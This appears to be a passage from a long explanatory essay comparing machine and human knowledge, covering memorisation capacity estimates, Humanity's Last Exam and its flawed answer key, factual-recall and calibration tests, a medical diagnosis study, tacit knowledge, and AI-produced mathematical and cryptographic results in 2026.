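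A birth date in these biographies has 67,200 possible values (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), so it contains about 16 bits. The city, university, subject and employer add about 31 bits, and the place of work adds none because it follows from the employer. The total is 47 bits per person. For 20 million people, that is about 930 million bits, which is close to Landauer's estimate for one adult.

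Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, all 20 million biographies would fit in a model with fewer than 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model could also answer questions about the biographies, not just recite them.

Real training text is less favourable for storing knowledge. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful material as they did without junk, even after seeing that material 100 times. Labelling the useful text, as a web address labels a Wikipedia article, raised the amount to half.

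Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw memorisation. They trained models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, and calculated how many fewer bits were needed to write down each sequence with the model's help. This saving measures how much the model has memorised, and it came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of small models and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, so the 3.6 figure does not hold for all models.

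At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 trillion bits, or 2,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion. The table repeats the calculation with the other measurements.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Storage of a trillion-parameter model, as a multiple of one adult's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1,000 |
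| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 3,600 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 780 |

All four results are in the range of Hinton's statements, but they are closer to upper limits than to measurements of real chatbots. A chatbot also uses its parameters for grammar, reasoning and programming. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' main table of capacities had about 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to a trillion means extrapolating more than 100,000-fold. The kinds of information also differ, since Landauer's estimate for an adult includes memories of faces, tunes and routes, while the experimental models memorized invented birthdays. Still, if only a tenth of a trillion-parameter model's 2 trillion bits held facts, that would be 200 times as many bits as Landauer estimated for an adult's memory.

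AI companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) estimated their size from what they know. He wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. That relationship implies that GPT-5.5 Pro has about 5.3 trillion parameters, though the figure could be from 1.7 to 17 trillion.

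Li also found that models of a given size got no better at recalling facts between September 2023 and June 2026, although small models became much better at reasoning. A model can work out a sum, but it has to store facts it can't deduce, such as the year a journal was founded. The finding supports the view that storage limits what a model knows without looking things up.

### Why the multiple doesn't extend to all people together

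The calculation compares a model with one adult. For everyone together, the result depends on how much of each person's knowledge other people share.

If all 8 billion people knew the same things, humanity would hold a billion bits and the model would hold 2,000 times as much. If nobody's knowledge overlapped, humanity would hold 8 billion billion bits, four million times as much as the model. The totals are equal when each person has 250 bits that nobody else has (2 × 10¹² ÷ 8 × 10⁹), which would take about two minutes to learn at Landauer's rate of two bits a second. Everyone must have far more than 250 private bits, such as where they left the car keys and what their daughter said at breakfast. If this private knowledge counts, people together know far more than any model.

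Most people who ask whether models know more than people probably mean knowledge that would be useful to somebody else, rather than personal details such as where their car keys are. Nobody has measured how much of that useful knowledge overlaps between people. If a tenth of what each specialist in a group knows is useful and unknown to the others, each contributes 100 million bits, and 20,000 specialists match the model's 2 trillion. If the share is only a thousandth, it takes 2 million specialists. The world has many more specialists than that, but their unique shares shrink as the group grows, because more of them have colleagues who know the same things.

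A million identical copies of a model hold no more knowledge than one copy, whereas a million people together know far more than any one of them. The sharing that Hinton described makes each copy better informed, but it also makes them identical.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Exams test what a model can state or use, which is closer to the definition of held knowledge than a count of bits. The best-known one is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI created because leading models were scoring over 90% on older tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how it was made:

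1. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Each question needed a short answer that was already known and hard to find by a quick search.
2. The organisers gave each question to several leading models. A short-answer question survived only if every model got it wrong.
3. About 13,000 questions passed this check, after more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements.
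4. The organisers and experienced reviewers picked the final questions and published 2,500 of them.

The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The first scores were very low, partly because the organisers had thrown out questions that models of the time could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 8.0% and o3-mini 13.4%. The organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5%. The leaderboard uses only the 2,158 questions without images. Fable 5's score includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's safeguards block a question. On one set of tests this happened in roughly 8% of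 tasks, mostly in science, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

The organisers wrote of a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they reported no score for people. A human score would depend heavily on who sat the exam. Suppose ecology makes up 2% of the exam and an ecologist answers 80% of those questions correctly, which earns her 1.6%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, would add at most about 5 points on average. She would score about 6% overall, far below Fable 5, but she might still beat it on ecology.

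All the question writers together would score close to 100%, because each writer already knew the answers to their own questions. An exam of this kind can show a machine catching up with all people together, but not overtaking them.

Other tests do have human baselines. Models now exceed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects published in 2020. Its creators estimated that specialists answering in their own fields would get about 90%. Ordinary people got about 35%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44% that year. BT's date of 2016–2020 was therefore not far off on the easy form of the one-person reading, although the best-read person in the world might well have beaten GPT-3. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 harder science questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs score 65% on it and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with web access. Scale Labs considers models to be at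 or above human level on both tests. Models also seem to pass the hard form in those sciences, at least on questions with short, definite answers.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. Reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts examine samples of the questions and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the published answers. For biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

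Outside reviewers found similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Other questions had more than one good answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

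If 15.4% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a perfect expert would score about 85%. Fable 5's 55.5% would then be about two-thirds of the achievable score, assuming none of its marks came from matching a wrong answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the exam. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score. Most models gained 8 to 10 percentage points on the repaired exam, including Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 40% to 48%. On the questions where the problem or its answer had been wrong, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%.

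Some of this gain may be artificial. Zhai and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, had several models attempt each question and used the results to help identify faulty questions. A question was more likely to attract attention if every model disagreed with the official answer than if a model happened to match an official answer that was wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, so the correction is probably in the right direction but could be too large.

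It is also unclear how much of the exam tests knowledge. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave its multiple-choice questions to 29 models. A single general reasoning ability accounted for most of the pattern in the results, and the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation they examined. If the exam measured separate stores of knowledge, some models should have been strong in chemistry and others in history. A model can therefore gain many marks by reasoning better, without learning any new facts.

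Artificial Analysis has since replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

### Recall tests and confident errors

The most common objection to claims like Hinton's is that models state false things with confidence. In the first results from Humanity's Last Exam, models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Their calibration errors, which measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 73% to 89%. Errors in the answer key explain a little of this. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the exam, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36%, because some of the confident answers marked wrong were right.

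Model rankings depend heavily on whether a test penalises errors. Li's recall test has no penalty, so "I don't know" gets the same mark as a made-up answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on this test than Opus 4.6, probably because it declined to answer more often and not because it knew less.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, penalises errors. A model's net score, which can range from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46.

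By these figures, Fable 5.1 must have got 22% of the questions wrong (68 − 46) and declined or partly answered the other 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis reports that the same share for Gemini 4 Carbon was only 11%. To reach a net score of 54 at that rate, Gemini must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. A lawyer checking an unfamiliar rule might well prefer Gemini, although it answered fewer questions correctly.

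The objection is therefore a good reason to count wrong answers, but not to disregard the right ones. People misremember things too, and a model that holds 68% of a long list of specialist facts across law, medicine and engineering would still know far more of them than any one person. In practice, though, a user often can't tell which answers are wrong. This problem is shrinking for some models. When another version of Gemini 4 didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time.

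Accuracy has also been rising. In March 2026 the best model on an earlier version of the test got 56%, according to a snapshot from Artificial Analysis. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 68% understates the improvement. The test's public and private questions give nearly identical scores, which suggests that developers haven't simply trained their models on the published answers.

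Models still have large gaps in their knowledge of obscure facts. The hardest grade of Li's test includes questions about computer scientists whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. The best models scored 22–28% in that grade, including some lucky guesses. A researcher's close colleagues would do much better on questions about that researcher.

### Using knowledge to reach a diagnosis

Besides recalling facts, a doctor has to decide which ones matter for a patient and what to find out next. Microsoft tested these skills in a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026 and that the company describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

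| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases, so the system's lead there didn't come only from having memorised more. But the comparison favours the system, because such cases are unusual enough for a journal to publish, and a hospital would normally bring in a specialist for them. Beating generalists on these cases supports the easy form of the one-person reading but not the hard form.

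The emergency cases are more persuasive because they are closer to what generalists see at work, and the system still led by 33 points. A simulation leaves out part of a doctor's job, such as noticing that a patient is more frightened than he admits or feeling that his abdomen is rigid. It also puts the patient's condition into words before anyone has to interpret it, which suits a language model.

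### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book he worked out a rule cyclists follow to keep their balance. When they start to fall to one side, they steer into a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of the lean and the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows the rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone ride.

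The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to build copies of a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with somebody who had already built one. The length of one electrical lead was important, and some builders got it right without realising it mattered.

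If much of what people know can't be put into words, a machine that has read everything could still lack most of it. Humanity's Last Exam wouldn't show this gap, because even the questions based on contributors' own experiments cover only what the contributors could write down.

The objection was stronger against Cyc, whose staff had to state every rule, than it is against neural networks, which learn from examples. Face recognition, one of Polanyi's examples, is now a common phone feature. Language models have learned how to word a letter of condolence from the writing of millions of people, though few people could reduce that skill to rules.

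The objection still holds where no examples exist for a machine to learn from. A caretaker may know how to start the village hall's boiler on a cold morning, but never have written down the method or filmed himself doing it. He could probably explain some of it in a minute, and a model could use the explanation. He knows the rest only by feel, such as how far to turn the valve before it sticks. There are many such skills, and robots may learn them by practising, but a chatbot can't learn them by reading.

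### Whether a model knows things or passes them on

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans raised a different objection in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 essay in *Science*. They argued that people should compare large models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, not with intelligent beings. Each of these technologies lets people use information that many others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, but people don't say that the price knows anything. Gopnik, a psychologist, has compared asking whether a language model is intelligent to asking whether a university library is.

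If they are right, Hinton's claim is true but uninteresting. For centuries, large libraries have held more than any one person could remember, so by that standard what BT forecast had already happened.

Unlike a library, a model can apply the information it stores. A library contains books on kidney disease, but a reader has to find the right page and work out whether it applies to her father. MAI-DxO chose which questions to ask about a new patient. Morris and colleagues found a sign of the same difference inside models. Once a model's training text exceeds what it can memorise, it starts to replace memorised passages with general patterns, which it can then apply to new cases.

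Gopnik would reply that applying patterns from existing text is different from discovering something new about the world. She tested this in 2023 with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy by asking children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with drawing, and a teapot, which has a round base. Even young children were good at choosing objects like the teapot, but most of the models did noticeably worse. Those models are now several generations old, and machines have since produced proofs that no person had found, so the result no longer shows what models can't do.

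Knowing something doesn't require having discovered it. A pharmacist can know the right dose of a kidney medicine from a textbook, without ever having run a trial. Most of what anyone knows came from other people in this way, so a model shouldn't be disqualified for learning from them too.

Farrell and his co-authors make a stronger case about where models get their knowledge. Li, who measured how much models know, similarly describes them as "compressed images of the expert discourse of their era". A model can only learn what specialists publish. If plumbers stop answering questions on public forums because their customers now ask a chatbot, later models will have less material to learn from about new kinds of valves.

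## Results that no person had found: machine discoveries in 2026

On its strongest reading, BT's knowledge forecast requires machines to discover more than people do, so a model that could only repeat what specialists had published would never meet it. In 2026 models began to produce new knowledge in quantity, mostly in mathematics. Lenat and Feigenbaum had made discovering new knowledge the last stage of their plan for Cyc. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing open problems were solved with AI between September and late November.

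### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by themselves and one. They seem to turn up at random, but a formula estimates quite well how many there are below any number. Below one million, the formula gives about 78,628 primes, and the true count is 78,498.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of this error in the prime count to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which he extended to complex numbers. Each complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it corresponds to a point on a plane. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Each of those other points adds a wave to the error, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. The wave grows like x^0.9 if the real part is 0.9, but only like √x if it is ½.

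The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these other points have a real part of ½. If the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x × ln x/(8π) except when x is quite small. This bound is about 550 when x is one million. When x is one trillion, it is about 1.1 million, compared with nearly 38 billion primes below x.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Machines had been getting closer for months. In August, Anthropic described a lesser result about the zeta function that Claude had found after being asked to prove the hypothesis. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros are all below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

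Alpöge and Claude worked on the full proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. For example, the proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and Claude suggested how long to make the chain, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics involved.

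However, a person may have proved the hypothesis before Claude did. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If the draft is correct, the year's most famous machine discovery wouldn't count as new knowledge, though Claude's route to the result could still be new.

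### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released a short note and the full proof in Lean, a formal language for proof checkers, instead of an ordinary paper. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a person writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and cites the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean accepts the conclusion because the sum is again twice a whole number. Lean rejects a proof that leaves out a step it can't fill in, even if the step is obvious to a person.

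Lean can't tell whether the author proved the right thing. Someone who had defined "even" as "divisible by four" by mistake would get a valid proof of a different theorem. A check therefore has to cover the statement as well as the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what volunteers did within a day of the release:

1. They relied on a statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had vetted carefully.
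2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The communities certified the proof as correct. None of these steps required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true.

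Understanding it will take much longer. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, uses "de Bruijn factor" for the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) describes two proofs of another conjecture that took roughly 700 and 1,200 lines of Lean per page. At those rates, 17 million lines correspond to 15,000 to 25,000 pages, which would take two to three and a half years to read at 20 pages a day. Both figures could be far lower if Claude's Lean is wordier than the Lean in those proofs.

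The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize. The conditions include suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

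### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released papers that settled the two largest open problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best plan within given limits.

Suppose a bakery earns $20 on a tray of bread, which takes one hour of oven time and 3 kg of flour, and $30 on a tray of cakes, which takes two hours and 1 kg. The bakery has ten hours of oven time and 15 kg of flour. Finding the most profitable mix is a linear programming problem, because the profit and all the limits are simple sums. On a graph with bread on one axis and cakes on the other, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. Here that corner is four trays of bread and three of cakes, which earn $170.

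George Dantzig invented the simplex method for problems like this when he worked for the US Air Force. The method starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better corners. It might start with baking nothing, move to five trays of cakes ($150), and then reach the best plan. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) reports that the method is still among the most widely used tools for supply-chain decisions after nearly 80 years.

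With thousands of products instead of two, the shape has thousands of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest route between any two corners never needs more than n − d edges, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. The bakery's shape has four sides and two dimensions, so the limit is two edges, which is enough. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. Researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is that some polynomial, such as n² or n³d², can serve as a limit for every shape.

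An OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in a 57-page paper. The conjecture was that the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners of a flat-sided shape never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the shape's number of dimensions and sides. The model showed that for any such polynomial, some shape has two corners that are further apart. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear* that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the conjecture. On the same day as the disproof, OpenAI also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, the subject of another collaboration that Kalai had led.

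Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method at the French research agency CNRS, wrote about the Hirsch proof in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* without having looked at it. She explains that she believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. The result rules out a simplex method that only moves from corner to corner and is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

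The result has little practical importance. The smallest shape in the proof has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion zeros. Working versions of the simplex method also use tricks, such as changing the limits very slightly. Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that the method runs in polynomial time with this trick. Together, the two results prove that the trick makes the method faster. Huiberts could draw this new conclusion without having read the machine's proof.

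### A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming

Since 1979 people have known methods that solve any linear programming problem in polynomial time, but the guaranteed maximum number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. If the baker measures her flour as 15.0374 kg instead of 15 kg, that maximum rises, though she has the same products and the same limits. Finding the highest of 20 prices, by contrast, takes 19 comparisons however many digits the prices have.

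A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming has a guarantee of the second kind, which depends only on the number of products and limits. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the search for one in his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and OpenAI's model found one. The Hirsch result shows that no method that only walks along the edges could have such a guarantee, so the model's algorithm must work differently.

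We know less about what people contributed here than in Alpöge's case. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes both proofs as machine-checked but notes that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing it used or how much people steered the model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that nearly all the results it released in October came from one agent and one prompt. The November papers may have been produced the same way. Kalai reports that Jesus De Loera, who told him about the results, was planning an online seminar to study them.

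### A signature scheme withdrawn in a day

In cryptography, machines have also found something that experts missed. A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update, but future quantum computers could forge many of the signatures in use today. HAWK was a candidate for a US signature standard that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it.

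In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 makes an attack 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, times easier. The research took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

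The designers could recognise the problem and act on it almost at once, so the machine was ahead of them on this point only very briefly.

### Whether machines can stay ahead

BT forecast that machine knowledge would exceed human knowledge. A published proof becomes human knowledge too, so it doesn't give machines the lasting lead that the forecast seems to imply. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true. As soon as they had a proof of the hypothesis, they could drop that assumption, and they gained all of those theorems without understanding the proof.

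A lasting lead would therefore require results that are too difficult or too numerous for people to absorb. The Riemann proof is the best candidate for a result that is too difficult. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, and Alpöge doesn't either.

Another of OpenAI's papers of 24 November contains a better example of a result that no person had found. The schoolbook method of multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with n rows and columns takes about n³ multiplications. The paper proves that the best possible method takes about n^(9/4). For 1,000 rows, that is roughly 5.6 million multiplications instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors.

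The argument also includes a bound on how many logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates, which grows faster than the length of the list. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), researchers had sought such a bound for decades, and one of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, thinks it may be more important than anything OpenAI's models had solved before.

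OpenAI hadn't presented the bound as a discovery. Zamir and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it while reading the paper, and New Scientist reported it ten days after publication. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* adds that Zamir found the text long and hard to follow, and that nobody had yet formalised the bound separately in Lean. For up to ten days, an important result was public and perhaps no person knew it was there, so the machine's lead was real but ended when the two specialists read the paper.

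Other machine results have been easier to absorb. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős's about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, and others have since tidied and extended it, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). In July, Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when certain formulas can be reversed. The counterexample fit in one social media post, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that its brevity made it easy to check. Mathematicians who examined OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it used things "that people had toyed with".

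Machines can also make their own proofs easier to understand. Tom Verhoeff, a retired Dutch mathematician, spent a year working with AI on a conjecture from 1965 about swapping neighbours in a row of dancers. The first proof was about 150 pages long. In September 2026 he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again without seeing that proof, and within a few hours the model found two new ideas that led to a proof of fewer than 30 pages. The Riemann proof may also get shorter, since its 17 million lines are a first version and people have had it for only two weeks.

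It isn't clear that machines hold this knowledge either. Unless Anthropic trains a later model on the proof, each new session of Claude has to search the files, much as a person would. A fairer test of understanding would be whether models can use the new ideas on other problems. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the November results in computer science come from one shared framework, which suggests that models can do this. One framework is also easier for people to learn than a dozen unrelated tricks.

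### When there are too many results to read

People might not be able to keep up with the number of results, even if they could understand each one. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, producing one result for each family would take about 1,100 hours. A specialist who needed two weeks to understand each family would need more than 14 years to understand them all.

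In principle, 372 mathematicians could get through the proofs in two weeks. But few people know any one subfield well, and those who do have other work and would also have to look for mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

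An independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study has asked for funding so that researchers can understand and absorb machine results, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The group also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that mathematicians can't use.

OpenAI promised to pay for workshops, and for a later release it recruited outside experts to explain the results. They included the scientists who had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about hard problems that a model had just disproved. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI left the release of its physics results to another group, which hadn't yet published anything. Most physicists can't absorb those results until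 the group publishes them, however simple they are, so a company could keep its machines ahead of nearly everyone just by not publishing.

### Machine results against human results

Nobody seems to have compared the total number of machine discoveries with the total number of human ones. The closest thing to such a count is a website that lists about 1,000 problems posed by Erdős. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone in AI*, about 380 of them had solutions by September 2025, nearly all found by people over several decades. Roughly 50 more were solved in early 2026, some by people, some by AI and some by both.

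Results that people and machines produced together make it difficult to count machine discoveries. In October two researchers at Microsoft, Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang, announced a proof of a 1995 conjecture about the best way to cut a high-dimensional shape in two. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) reports that they and their AI agents explored more than 100 approaches. The agents helped find a useful criterion, and the researchers saw that they could apply it repeatedly to sharpen the result. Agents working alone on a similar budget had failed. Counting every result with an essential machine contribution as a machine discovery would include this proof, even though it was also the researchers' discovery.

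What is counted matters even more. Mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be a few per cent of the total at most. If only famous open problems count, machines and people working with them probably solved more in the autumn of 2026 than unaided people did. But Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) points out that none of these results settles P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

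### Where checking needs an experiment

In most other sciences, a machine can't confirm a result by running a proof checker. Suppose a gardening club asks a model for a tomato that survives a new blight, and the model suggests 500 promising crosses in an afternoon. If the club has room to test 20 each summer, testing them all will take 25 years. One of the crosses may survive the blight, but nobody will know which one until somebody grows it.

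Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, reported a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

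These are scientists' own impressions, and programmers in METR's first trial were very wrong about how much time AI saved them. Scientists can probably judge better whether their list of untested ideas is growing, but the survey can't show that AI is the cause. The list would also grow if a laboratory lost a technician. Still, the result is what one would expect if AI made ideas easier to produce but not easier to test. If so, faster machine discovery in fields like biology and materials science depends on more laboratories, robots and trial patients, or on simulations good enough to replace some experiments.

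Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff who responded to a survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress.

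Both groups answered in August, before the autumn proofs. Forecasters have recently been too cautious about mathematics. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Nobel question is harder to judge from that record, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the science prizes usually reward findings that experiments or long use have confirmed. The question's phrase "capable of" is also vague, since a model might propose the right drug in 2029 and doctors might need until 2040 to show that it works. BT's timeline had an AI actually winning a Nobel Prize in the 2020s, which would also require the committee to change its rules, because the science prizes go to people.
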